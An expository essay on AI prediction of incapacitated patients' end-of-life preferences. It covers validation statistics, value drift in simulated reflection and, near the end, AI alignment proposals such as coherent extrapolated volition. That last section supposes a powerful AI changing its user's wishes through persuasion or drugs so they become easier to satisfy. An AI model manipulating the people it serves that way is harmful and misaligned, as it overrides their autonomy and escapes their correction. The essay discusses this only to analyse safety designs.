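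In the sample results for Alice, the evidence against life support includes her signing up as an organ donor. The evidence in favour includes an email telling new colleagues that her faith was a big part of who she was. Neither record mentions life support, so the system has to classify them by assuming something about what donors and religious people tend to want. Ruth's daughter would make similar assumptions if she read her mother's letters, because nobody can interpret evidence about one person without some idea of what people are like.

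So a more reasonable second standard is that the family should be able to see the evidence and judge the inference for themselves. It can't require that general knowledge play no part. The retriever meets this standard far better than a fine-tuned P4 does, and a model that cites records given in its prompt falls somewhere in between.

Because the retriever quotes private messages verbatim, it could reveal a patient's affair or sexual orientation to her family. It also exposes the people who wrote to her. Marchegiani admits that the privacy risk is worse than with a P4, and suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could check the results first. The sorting may also be unreliable, since "I want to be kept alive" and "I do not want to be kept alive" are about the same subject and use nearly the same words. Somebody would have to check that each passage was in the right group.

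Marchegiani concedes in a note that the accuracy of a P4 without direct evidence is an empirical question. If it clearly outperformed the retriever, families would have to weigh the extra accuracy against the loss of transparency. The right experiment would be to give some relatives the retrieved passages, others a P4's prediction and others both, and see who predicts best.

### Ruth's two records

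A retriever would probably find Ruth's email, since it is about living without speech. It might well miss her decision at 69, which may be recorded only in a consent form and some messages about appointments, none of which resembles a sentence about wanting to be kept alive. The results would then show one clear statement against treatment and nothing in favour. Ruth's daughter remembers the treatment and could correct this. A court-appointed stranger would see only the email, which would look more decisive than it is because it is in Ruth's own words.

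A P4 fine-tuned on everything Ruth wrote would have the opposite problem. It might learn almost nothing from the two relevant records because they would be mixed in with thousands of messages about other things. Its answer would probably match what people generally say about a one-in-four chance of recovery, in phrases her daughter would recognise as Ruth's.

A better approach is to give a model both records, with their dates, in its prompt. A good model could then show that the email concerns a life without speech, that Ruth later put up with a great deal to stay alive, and that neither record covers a 25% chance of talking again. Her daughter could have worked this out herself. If the model also predicts that Ruth would continue, that prediction has to draw on what it has learned about people in general.

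The daughter can check whether the records affect the model's estimate by running it with both records, with each one alone, and with neither. In the invented figures from the earlier calculation, 80 out of 100 people like Ruth would want to continue, so the estimate should be 80% with neither record, about 67% with only the email, about 86% with only the treatment, and 75% with both. Testing each record alone matters because their effects partly cancel out when both are included. If the estimate is roughly the same in all four cases, the model isn't using Ruth's records.

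Marchegiani's dilemma therefore nearly holds for Ruth, who left two relevant records that her daughter can read in a few minutes. It is less convincing for a patient who left hundreds of small clues and has no relative to piece them together.

Ruth's case also suggests a better time to use a P4. *The Enduring Promise* welcomes other writers' suggestion that the model draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve while still well. At 69, Ruth could have read a draft that quoted her old email and said whether she still agreed with it. She would have had to watch for the problem Choo describes and strike out any sentence that sounded wise but wasn't what she thought.

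## Testing a model when the right answer cannot be observed

Ruth could have corrected a draft directive at 69, but at 71 she can't correct a model's answer, and nobody else knows for certain what she would have said. Doctors can at least find out later whether software read a scan correctly, but Starke and Jox point out that end-of-life decisions allow no such check.

### Why no test is decisive

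Proponents of the P4 accept that nobody may ever be able to validate its predictions to everyone's satisfaction. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* gives four reasons. The patient may have left no record that settles the question. She can't confirm the answer while she lacks capacity. If she dies or never regains capacity, she can't confirm it later. If she does recover, the illness may have changed her by the time she answers.

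These problems come from incapacity, so they affect a daughter's guess as much as a model's output. For some patients there is also no right answer to predict, which would be true of Ruth if she was so evenly divided that she could have chosen either way.

A hospital couldn't measure a model's accuracy by using it for a few years and counting complaints, because it would hear mostly about one kind of mistake. If the model wrongly outputs "continue", the patient may recover and tell her doctors that she never wanted the treatment, but if it wrongly outputs "stop", she will probably be dead. Adjusting the model in response to the complaints would make it more likely to output "stop".

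### Three substitutes for the missing answer

Researchers therefore test predictions on people who can answer, usually with imagined scenarios like those in the surrogate studies. This is inexpensive and gives a clear result, but, as Broström pointed out, people are answering in advance about a condition they are not in.

Some of those answers may also rest on false beliefs about how many patients survive resuscitation, as Meier, Vilpert and colleagues warn in their analysis of a survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. If a model predicts such an answer, the test counts the prediction as correct even though the answer rests on a mistake.

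*The Enduring Promise* suggests also testing the model on people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would give the model only records from before the loss and compare its prediction with what the person said shortly before losing capacity. The timing is much better, but the sample is unrepresentative. Researchers can plan interviews with people who have a progressive illness, whereas Ruth would be included only if she had happened to be interviewed in the week before her stroke. People who are too ill or confused to be interviewed drop out, and the rest may be in a temporary low, like the older people who wanted less treatment just after a hospital stay.

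Researchers can also ask patients after they recover. These patients have been through the illness, but they are only the ones who survived and regained capacity, often because doctors treated them. They also know how things turned out, which may influence their answers. A man who is back at home may sincerely say that he would always have wanted the ventilator.

The three methods go wrong in different ways, so a model that did well on all of them would be harder to dismiss. *The Enduring Promise* also recommends comparing methods instead of asking whether any is certain. If Ruth's daughter and a model both predict Ruth's answers to the same scenarios, a flaw in the scenarios affects both predictions.

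Moving from surveys to real cases may not affect surrogates and models equally. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates are less accurate in real cases, because grief and stress make it harder to reason and to take in medical facts. Models don't have this problem, so a survey may understate a model's advantage. But the survey also supplies the model with a clear description of the illness, whereas in a real case someone has to enter a prognosis that could be wrong within days.

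Another way to be sure of the right answer is to test the model on invented patients. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 synthetic patients, whose answers were known because the researchers had generated them. This kind of test can show whether a model picks up a pattern of choices from examples, but not whether real patients choose that consistently.

### What 96% agreement can hide

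Even when everyone agrees on the correct answers, a high score can mean very little. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients who had come to a Michigan emergency department for something other than a stroke. Each patient named a companion to act as surrogate. The patient and companion separately made a choice about each of four hypothetical strokes, and the companion also rated how certain they were that the patient had made the same choice.

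In the first scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Both people chose the drug in 191 pairs (95.5%), and both refused it in one pair (0.5%). The other eight pairs disagreed, so raw agreement was 96%.

But 195 of the 200 patients said yes to the drug, and so did 195 of the companions. If each companion had been paired with a random patient, both would have said yes in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of pairs, and both would have said no in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%, so they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time.

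Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The real pairs agreed 192 times out of 200, and shuffled pairs would have agreed about 190 times, so knowing the patient added about two matches.

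A rule that answered "yes" for everyone would have been right about 195 patients, three more than the companions were. The same thing happened in the other scenarios:

| Choice offered | Companion agreed with patient | Commonest answer for everyone | Kappa | Patients in the minority whose companion agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 2 of 19 |
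| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 9 of 43 |
| Drug or an adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 41 of 84 |

Across all four scenarios, the companions agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer to each scenario would have matched the patients' answers 81% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because this rule requires knowing in advance what most people want, but a population survey could provide that without any information about the individual patient.

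Bryant and colleagues think kappa makes their companions look worse than they were. When almost everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that even a few mismatches push kappa close to zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Bryant and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.96 for the first scenario.

AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often two people agree, but the wrong measure of whether a predictor captures anything specific to the patient. Families need that specific information from a model trained on their mother's letters, because they can already guess what almost anyone would choose. Predicting "yes" for everyone would get an AC1 of about 0.97 in the first scenario, higher than the companions' score, and a kappa of exactly zero.

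Still, the low kappa doesn't prove that the companions knew nothing, because only five patients refused the drug and a single pair can change kappa a lot. If the one companion who matched a refusal had said "yes" instead, kappa would have fallen from 0.18 to about −0.02. The first scenario therefore can't separate a good predictor from a bad one, despite its 96% agreement.

### Answers that have gone out of date

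A test can also use the wrong answer key. Suppose a model matches the preference in a person's records with probability 0.8. Suppose too that there is a 30% chance that she has changed her mind since then, and that this is independent of whether the model got the record right. On a yes-or-no question, the model can match her later preference in two ways:

- It was right about the record and she hasn't changed her mind: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
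- It was wrong about the record, but she has since changed to the answer it gave: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The total is 0.62. Researchers who scored the model against the old record would still report 80%.

A model that predicted the record perfectly would reach only 70%. If the 80% model used more recent records, so that the chance of a change fell to 10%, it would reach 74%. In this example, using more recent records helps more than perfecting the model.

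The independence assumption matters because the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how much the model's mistakes overlap with the changes of mind. There is some reason to expect overlap, since refusals tend to last longer than acceptances. If the model mostly errs by predicting refusal for people who said yes, some of those people will later change to no, and the prediction will then be right. Some apparent changes of mind are only noise, so the 30% should not be taken directly from a survey that counted every altered answer.

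In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) uses the term "frozen self" for the error of presenting outdated values as current ones, and recommends updates marked with their dates. Researchers can measure this error directly by giving the model a person's records up to, say, 2015 and comparing its predictions with what she said in 2016, 2020 and 2025. An accuracy score based on last month's messages would be much too high for Ruth, whose email is thirteen years old.

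### Whether "80% sure" comes true 80% of the time

A model's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that if it gives an 80% probability to its prediction for each of 100 people, about 80 of those predictions should be right. Ruth's daughter might reasonably act differently on an 80% prediction than on a 55% one, but only if the model is calibrated.

To check a model's calibration, researchers group its predictions by stated probability and count how many in each group were correct. This requires predictions about many people. With only 20 predictions at 80%, a perfectly calibrated model could easily get 13 to 19 right (65% to 95%).

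This check is still needed when a model becomes more confident. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-4's stated confidence rose from 75.6 when it had one of a patient's earlier choices to around 79 when it had three or five. The increase is an improvement only if the predictions became more accurate to match, and they say that calibration still needs work.

Relatives aren't well calibrated either. In the stroke study, the companions' average certainty fell from 8.4 out of 10 in the first scenario to 7.5 in the last, so they were somewhat aware of when their answers were less reliable. But agreement fell from 96% to 49%. In the Swiss survey of couples, Meier and colleagues found that 42% of people who believed they knew their partner's wishes were wrong about how much choosing the place of death mattered to their partner. Neither group was asked for probabilities, so nobody can calculate exactly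 how overconfident they were.

Calibration is not enough either. If 60% of people want a treatment, a model that outputs "60%" for everyone is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one patient from another. Calibration also depends on the answers used to check it. The model in the last example could be perfectly calibrated against old records, yet its "80% sure" predictions would be correct only 62% of the time for the people those records describe.

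### Who bears the errors

An overall score counts all mistakes equally. Ahmad argues that wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation is worse than wrongly predicting that she would accept it, because the first error can permanently deny her life-saving treatment, while doctors and relatives can still review the second. He suggests penalising wrong predictions of refusal more heavily when training a model.

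This fits Ruth's case, because doctors who continue her ventilator today can switch it off next month. It fits less well for an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who would have refused blood, because doctors can't undo a transfusion. Suppose one model wrongly predicts refusal for 15 patients in 100 and acceptance for five, and another does the reverse. Both are 80% accurate. Which is better depends on how bad each error is for the decision at hand, a moral judgment researchers shouldn't hide in a single score.

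Errors can also be much more common in one group. If a model is right about 83% of the majority and 53% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, its overall accuracy is 80%. Even a careful test could miss this gap. Bryant and colleagues' 200 patients included only 14 African Americans, far too few to show whether companions were less accurate for them. The patients' average age was 46, younger than most people who have strokes.

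Researchers should compare how often the model's predictions are wrong in each group. They should check the predictions against answers that people gave themselves, because hospital orders record what doctors wrote down. Making the model predict refusal equally often for every group would be a mistake. Ahmad notes that in the United States, Black patients have do-not-resuscitate orders less often than white patients do. Some of the difference may reflect what people want, and some may reflect mistrust or poor communication, so forcing the rates to match would override real preferences along with the bias.

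Even those answers can be incomplete. Ahmad asks whose moral framework defines the "ground truth", since many Western data sets assume that a patient decides alone. If a woman would have wanted her family to discuss the decision and make it together, a form that offers only "yes" and "no" has no correct answer for her. The stroke study didn't let anyone answer "undecided", and its investigators acknowledge that this pushed people into choices they weren't comfortable with.

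### Hard cases and unusual people

A model can easily score well on questions that most people answer the same way, so researchers should include some that divide people and look closely at how the model does for those who give the less common answer. Marchegiani fears that a P4 may fill gaps in what it knows about a patient with common opinion. For a typical patient, such a P4 may give the same answer as one that has learned her values. A test therefore has to include people for whom the two would differ, such as a devout man who nevertheless wants treatment stopped.

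People can also disagree about a question because they don't understand it. The adaptive trial in the stroke study changed patients' odds of getting each treatment as results came in, and Bryant and colleagues suspect that confusion about this explains some of the disagreement. If a patient would have answered differently an hour later, neither her companion nor a model could have reliably predicted her answer. Researchers therefore need to ask people the same question again after a short interval to measure how consistent their answers are, since that limits how accurately anyone can predict them.

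Ferrario and colleagues describe a "race for Px", in which ever more personal data and more advanced methods are meant to bring predictions closer to patients' true preferences. Without hard cases, nobody can tell whether the extra data are helping or whether the newer models are just better at guessing what most people want.

### What a credible test report must show

Before Ruth's daughter gives any weight to a model's accuracy, she or her mother's doctors should be able to find the following in the report:

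- where the "right" answers came from, how old the records were, and how often people repeated their own answers;
- the model's score beside those of relatives and of the commonest answer, on the same people and questions;
- kappa, or accuracy among people who gave the less common answer;
- how often predictions at each level of confidence came true, with the number of cases;
- wrongful predictions of refusal and of acceptance, counted separately for each group large enough to measure;
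- results on contested questions that the researchers chose before they saw the scores;
- how often the model gave no clear answer, and how the researchers scored that.

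## How much reflection to allow the simulated self

Even if a model of Ruth passed every test, her daughter would still have to choose how long the simulated Ruth may think before she answers. If she answers at once, from what Ruth knew the day before her stroke, she will repeat Ruth's mistakes, which may include the belief that nobody who loses her speech is ever happy again. If she is allowed to read, argue and reconsider for as long as she likes, she can correct that mistake, but she may also come to want something Ruth would have rejected.

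Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes a similar dilemma for AI advisers that learn a living user's values. An adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept every change. When a user disowns a value the adviser attributes to her, Lang sees three possible explanations: the adviser was wrong about her, she has really changed, or she is making excuses for not living up to it. He proposes that they reason it out together, and that the adviser expect better reasons for a sudden, large change than for a small one. Ruth can't take part in that conversation, so if the simulated Ruth thought for a week and stopped caring about talking with her family, her daughter could not ask the real Ruth why.

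### What an informed self would want

The case for letting the simulation learn and think comes largely from theories of well-being. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds such a theory in steps. Suppose that whatever a person wants is good for her. Then a dangerous drug is good for someone who wants it only because she doesn't know its long-term effects. It seems better to ask what she would want if she knew them. But she might not understand the information, so we have to imagine that she can. She might not know what the alternatives would be like, so we have to imagine that she has experienced them. We also have to imagine that she reasons well about how to get what she wants.

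Richard Brandt defended a theory of this kind in 1979. Railton's theory is another, and it has the same form as the advice wording. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Railton's description of the informed person, who has "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full knowledge of his own psychology, circumstances and history.

On a theory like this, the simulated Ruth should know what it is like to live without speech and to regain it after long treatment. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of his argument, goes through the ways a person might become fully informed about different lives. If she only reads about a life, she may miss what living it would reveal. If she lives one life after another and remembers them all, she knows too much to live the later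 ones as the actual person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the lives differently at different times, and someone has to combine those judgments.

Suppose one simulated Ruth spends five years without speech, adapts and finds life good. Another spends the same five years talking with her family and thinks losing her speech would be unbearable. A Ruth who remembered both lives would not have lived either one the way the real Ruth would.

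*Against utilitarianism* replies that Sobel's argument assumes the informed self must never make a mistake. It also describes Stephen Campbell's reply that people compare things imperfectly all the time, even flavours of ice cream. This is a good defence for practical purposes, because Ruth's daughter needs to compare only a few possible outcomes, and a rough comparison by a better-informed Ruth could still improve on an uninformed one.

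Connie Rosati raised two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviews. She argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. For example, someone might hurt her friends by freely pointing out their faults. To understand fully what this does to them, her informed self would need empathy that she lacks. The actual person might not care what this more empathetic self wanted for her, and Rosati thinks the informed self would then lack authority over her.

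Rosati's other objection is close to Sobel's. To appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, an adviser would have to change personality to suit each one. Rosati argues that such an adviser would have no independent personality on which to base a preference for either life.

Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible, and points out that her objections don't apply to a more modest theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals as part of her motivation. If he is right, a model of Ruth should include the kind of person she wanted to be as well as what she wanted.

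Norlin's limit works well in Ruth's case. A doctor could have told her over a few conversations what life without speech is like, and she could have taken it in without becoming a different person. A simulation that learned the same things could reasonably be said to represent her.

Even so, learning new facts can change a person in ways the facts don't make necessary. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, although the facts make it equally reasonable not to. The convert wants his actual self to follow him, though from the actual self's point of view that would be unreasonable. Shemmer therefore proposes that an informed self should give only advice that it could in principle justify to the actual person, or to someone that person reasonably trusts. If the simulated Ruth converted to a new religion and refused the ventilator because of it, her daughter would have no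 reason to treat the refusal as Ruth's.

### Whether improving the self makes sense

Enoch, who defends a limited role for hypothetical consent, also asks why anyone should idealise people's desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates Enoch's objection with a watch. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them first.

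Sobel answers that the improvements give the person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between flavours to learn what each is really like. She can do this without believing that one flavour is best regardless of what anyone likes.

The watch objection is much weaker against a simulation of Ruth, because the simulation is supposed to work like a watch. It is meant to track what Ruth cared about, which doesn't depend on the simulation's output. Her daughter can correct the simulation's false beliefs or remove a bad mood if that shows more clearly what Ruth cared about. But she shouldn't give it new values, even admirable ones, because they would make it a worse guide to Ruth.

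This limit on reflection is useful, but it doesn't settle every case. If Ruth never decided whether talking with her family mattered more than staying alive, the simulation has no decision to reveal. Further reflection might produce one, but then the method of reflection could determine the result.

### Joe Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in 2021 by questioning the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. He had been inclined to accept the view, and he begins with its main attraction, that it allows people to be wrong about what they should value.

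In Carlsmith's simplest example, a man wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. Learning this would correct his mistake without changing what he cares about. Most of the other examples are harder. In one, a woman wants a colleague to suffer and also wishes that she didn't want this. To idealise her, someone has to decide which desire should take priority.

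Carlsmith thinks that human values are too mixed up with beliefs, habits and ways of thinking for engineers to hold them fixed while adding knowledge. Engineers might be able to do this with a robot, by leaving its programmed goal alone while making it more intelligent. A person's values depend partly on how she resolves her inner conflicts, so someone has to choose a procedure for resolving them.

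The most obvious procedure is to give the simulated self full information. But no human brain could hold all the facts, so Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light passing between tiny machines. He can't explain their appeal to the original Joe, except by comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz. He insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

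The original Joe would agree with Galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but this doesn't tell him whether to trust the process. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or his values may no longer have much to do with Joe's.

Carlsmith finds it just as hard to tell insight from what he calls "mind-hacking". Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to him too might call the book brainwashing, but after reading it he would call it insight. We could reject any method of persuasion that would work for any message, but the novel's method might work only for egoism. People would also have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and we don't usually think this makes their attachment illegitimate.

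Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure:

- **Choose it without relying on the person's attitudes.** Even complete information doesn't settle how she should weigh her conflicting values. It also leaves open whether she should reflect calmly or passionately, and in what order she should learn things.
- **Use the attitudes she actually has.** She may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about everything else. If her present view of reflection is final, she also has no way to discover that it is mistaken.
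- **Use the attitudes she would have after idealisation.** This is circular, because someone first has to decide how to idealise her. It is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by using the best voting system.

The simulated self may also approve of its reflection only because the reflection changed its values. A man brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may sincerely regard the brainwashing as enlightenment, so his approval doesn't show that the process was good. Further checks could be mistaken too, and there seems to be no natural place to stop adding them.

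Carlsmith still thinks imagining better-informed selves can be useful. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so different idealised selves may agree on a good deal. He also trusts an imagined "ghost" of himself that could observe the whole world but would be only about as intelligent as he is. He treats such selves as advisers and thinks the actual person must choose how far to follow them.

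This is a reasonable answer for Carlsmith, who can hear the advice and reject it, but Ruth can't do that. If two versions of her reach different conclusions, someone else has to choose between them.

### Stable values may not be faithful values

It is tempting to let the simulated Ruth reflect until she stops changing her mind. Her values would then have reflective stability, meaning that she would keep them after examining them and having the chance to change them. If V stands for a set of values and R for a round of reflection, V is stable when:

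R(V) = V

Mathematicians call such a V a fixed point of R. Another round of reflection leaves it unchanged.

Many different values can meet this condition. Yudkowsky (2016), writing about AI safety in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. An AI that wanted only paperclips would similarly refuse to become less interested in them. Yudkowsky points out that greater intelligence tends to correct an AI's mistakes about physics but wouldn't correct a goal like this.

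An invented example shows how Ruth could also end up with different outlooks. Suppose we describe her outlook with a number from 1 to 9. Above 5, staying alive matters more to her than avoiding life without speech; below 5, it matters less; at 5, the two matter equally.

Suppose reflection strengthens whichever side is ahead, because she keeps finding more reasons for it. Each round adds one to a number above 5, up to a maximum of 9, and subtracts one from a number below 5, down to a minimum of 1. A 5 doesn't change. The fixed points are therefore 1, 5 and 9.

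Ruth starts at 5. She reads testimony from people who adapted to life without speech, which raises her number by two, and an account of a family exhausted by years of care, which lowers it by two. After each reading, she reflects until her number stops changing.

| Order of reading | How her number changes | Final number |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony, then family's account | 5 → 7 → 8 → 9, then 7 → 8 → 9 | 9 |
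| Family's account, then testimony | 5 → 3 → 2 → 1, then 3 → 2 → 1 | 1 |
| Both at once | Stays at 5 | 5 |

The simulated Ruth starts with the same values and reads the same two documents each time. All three results are stable, but one favours treatment, one opposes it and one leaves her undecided. An operator who happened to load the testimony first could thereby decide whether the real Ruth stayed on the ventilator.

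Reflection may also alternate between two answers without settling. Suppose whenever the simulated Ruth decides to continue treatment, she thinks about years without speech and changes her mind. When she decides to stop, she thinks about the conversations she might miss and changes it back. Then R(continue) = stop and R(stop) = continue, so R has no fixed point. After four rounds she is back at her first answer, and after five she gives the opposite one.

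*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a similar cycle. If you marry, you become so demanding that you would rather be single, but if you stay single, you become less demanding and would rather be married. In another example, you come to prefer whichever life you chose, so both choices are fixed points.

The simulated Ruth could also approve every change and still end up somewhere she would originally have rejected. Suppose, on the same scale, that she accepts any change of up to two points. At 3 she would agree to move to 5, at 5 to 7, and at 7 to 9. But at 3 she would refuse to become the Ruth at 9, who is six points away.

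Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) describes a series of selves who try to become more altruistic, each choosing the next. Their concern eventually spreads far beyond people and animals. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagines showing this chain to an AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks for the "first forbidden transition" and a general rule against it, both of which are hard to supply.

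Other commenters defend the later selves. One compares the first self to an 18th-century white man who rejects rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. His horror at the conclusion doesn't show that it is wrong. This is a strong reply if the aim is to find better values, but Ruth's daughter wants to know what her mother would have wanted. A wiser Ruth whom the original would disown might have better values and still be a worse guide to that.

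The underlying problem, Armstrong explains in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, is that reflection stops when the current values no longer call for any change, even if they no longer resemble the starting values. Mistakes during reflection make false stopping points more likely. For example, someone may struggle to balance the preservation of human cultures against individual freedom. If he drops one of these values by mistake, the conflict disappears, and he has little reason to restore the lost value.

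A simulated Ruth who stopped caring about conversation would find the ventilator decision much easier. Her answers would be more consistent than the real Ruth's, and Ruth's daughter might take this as a sign that the simulation was working well.

### Thinking for too long

Armstrong has also warned about value drift in AI safety proposals that delegate decisions to idealised people, sometimes after ten thousand years of simulated thought. Asking what a copy of him would do after thinking about morality for that long seems to him to invite drift, especially since it is hard to define what counts as a copy of him thinking.

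He contrasts this with asking ten copies of himself to spend a subjective week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample for each. This seems much safer to him because the task is short and specific. For tasks in between, he suggests looking at how long the thinking lasts, what kind of problem it is about and how much information comes out.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied in the comments that the simulated person could spend the first few years working out how to prevent drift in the remaining years. Dai was more worried about isolation, since someone who thought alone for even a few years would probably go crazy. Designers would first have to figure out how a group of simulated people could live and think together.

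Armstrong answered that he had already found problems in such schemes that other people had not expected. He did not trust most people to notice them from inside a simulation, and he barely trusted himself. He compared the idea to locking AI safety researchers in a house without the internet for ten years. He thought people would see the flaws in that plan at once but be less critical of a simulation.

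Dai agreed that the social side was probably the hardest part. But he expected that the real world would soon become strange enough to change people's values too, so a well-designed simulation might be the safer place to think.

Dai's comparison matters for someone deciding where to do years of philosophy. It is much less relevant to Ruth, because changes in the outside world would not make a changed simulation better evidence of what she valued before her stroke. His suggestion that the simulated person could work out how to prevent drift depends on her recognising the danger before her values change and continuing to care about it.

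Answering Ruth's question is a much narrower task than working out a whole morality, though her daughter can't check the answer the way she could check a proof. A capable patient might have a few conversations with her doctor and some days to think, so there is little reason to give the simulation years.

If the simulation is a language model, long reflection could also magnify a small error about Ruth, because the model's output at each stage becomes part of its input at the next. Some models already tend to give common opinions when they imitate a particular person. If the simulated Ruth's views became more conventional as she reflected, Ruth's daughter might mistake the model's bias for a change in her mother's mind.

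### Comparing safeguards

A time limit is the simplest safeguard. It helps keep the simulation close to its starting point and can match the time a capable patient would have to decide. But one persuasive document could change the simulated Ruth's mind within minutes, and if she keeps switching between answers, the limit determines which one she gives. Her daughter should therefore see answers from several points during the reflection, with the reasons for any change.

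Another safeguard is to keep an unchanged copy of the simulated Ruth and have it judge the latest values against its own at each checkpoint. If it compared them only with the values at the previous checkpoint, many small changes could still add up to a change of any size. In the example with the two-point limit, the copy at 3 would accept 5 but reject 7.

The reflecting simulation must not be able to change the judge. Lang describes a similar problem for an AI adviser that can revise its own rules for accepting changes. By approving a revision, the adviser could lose the authority that its approval depended on.

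A judge whose values stay fixed may also block improvements. One commenter on Armstrong's chain points out that a profoundly racist person would never approve non-racist values, even if he would come to hold them after learning more and thinking with fewer biases. As a compromise, the commenter suggests letting the person's values move only two or three steps from where they started.

For Ruth, a better compromise is to give the unchanged copy any new facts before asking for its verdict. Suppose the reflecting Ruth favours treatment because she has learned that many people with severe disabilities say they are happy. The copy can learn this too and see whether it changes its mind. If the reflecting Ruth favours treatment because she no longer cares about talking with her family, the copy can reject the change.

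The new reasons should be short and plain enough for Ruth's daughter to check. Another commenter asks whether hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation would count as convincing the original self. A judge that listened to hours of skilled argument might drift too. A checkpoint also can't detect errors the model started with, because the unchanged copy has them too.

Running the simulation several times can reveal problems that a single run would not. The operator can start each run from the same simulated Ruth but vary the order of the documents and the wording of the arguments. In the numerical example, this would show that she could end at 1, 5 or 9, so her daughter would know that reflection had not uncovered one settled answer.

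Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. Armstrong suggests in the comments on *Mahatma Armstrong* that if there are few possible endpoints, the process determines the result more than the initial values do. Another commenter replies that this might instead mean that objective morality exists. Either way, Ruth's daughter would learn little about her mother in particular from the agreement.

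She could test for this by putting simulations of very different people through the same reflection. If the simulations of Ruth and of a man who had always refused life support both ended up wanting the ventilator for the same reasons, the reflection would probably have removed the differences she wanted to learn about.

These safeguards work best together. The simulated Ruth could first answer as she was the day before her stroke. She could then learn the medical facts, read accounts of good and bad outcomes in several orders, and think for about as long as a real patient would before answering again. Her daughter should take any change in the answer seriously if it depends on a fact Ruth didn't know, and set it aside if it depends on a value Ruth didn't have. If the change resolves a conflict between two things Ruth valued, her daughter should treat the new answer as one decision her mother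 might have reached.

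## Letting a simulated past person set an AI system's goals

Ruth's daughter would consult her mother's past self because Ruth can no longer answer. Some AI safety researchers want to consult a person's past self even though the person can still answer, because a powerful AI system may have interfered with what that person now wants.

Suppose engineers build a system whose goal is to satisfy its user. If the system is capable enough, changing her wishes may be easier than granting them. It could persuade or drug her until she wants something easy to supply. A rule against manipulation would have to define manipulation, which is hard to distinguish from helping her gain insight. But the system can't change what she was like before it existed, so if its goal depends on what she would have said then, it seems to gain nothing by manipulating her now.

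These researchers are planning for AI that could outthink its makers. They publish mostly in blog posts and have so far produced definitions and arguments, but no working systems.

### Fred's diamond and the simulated philosopher

EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the broader approach, which usually goes by that name. Designers specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them.

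*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

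Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find a much wiser Fred's wishes incomprehensible. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to be easier for distant selves to forbid things than to demand them. If our far wiser selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. He also wanted a young AI to stop or call a programmer, instead of guessing, when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic.

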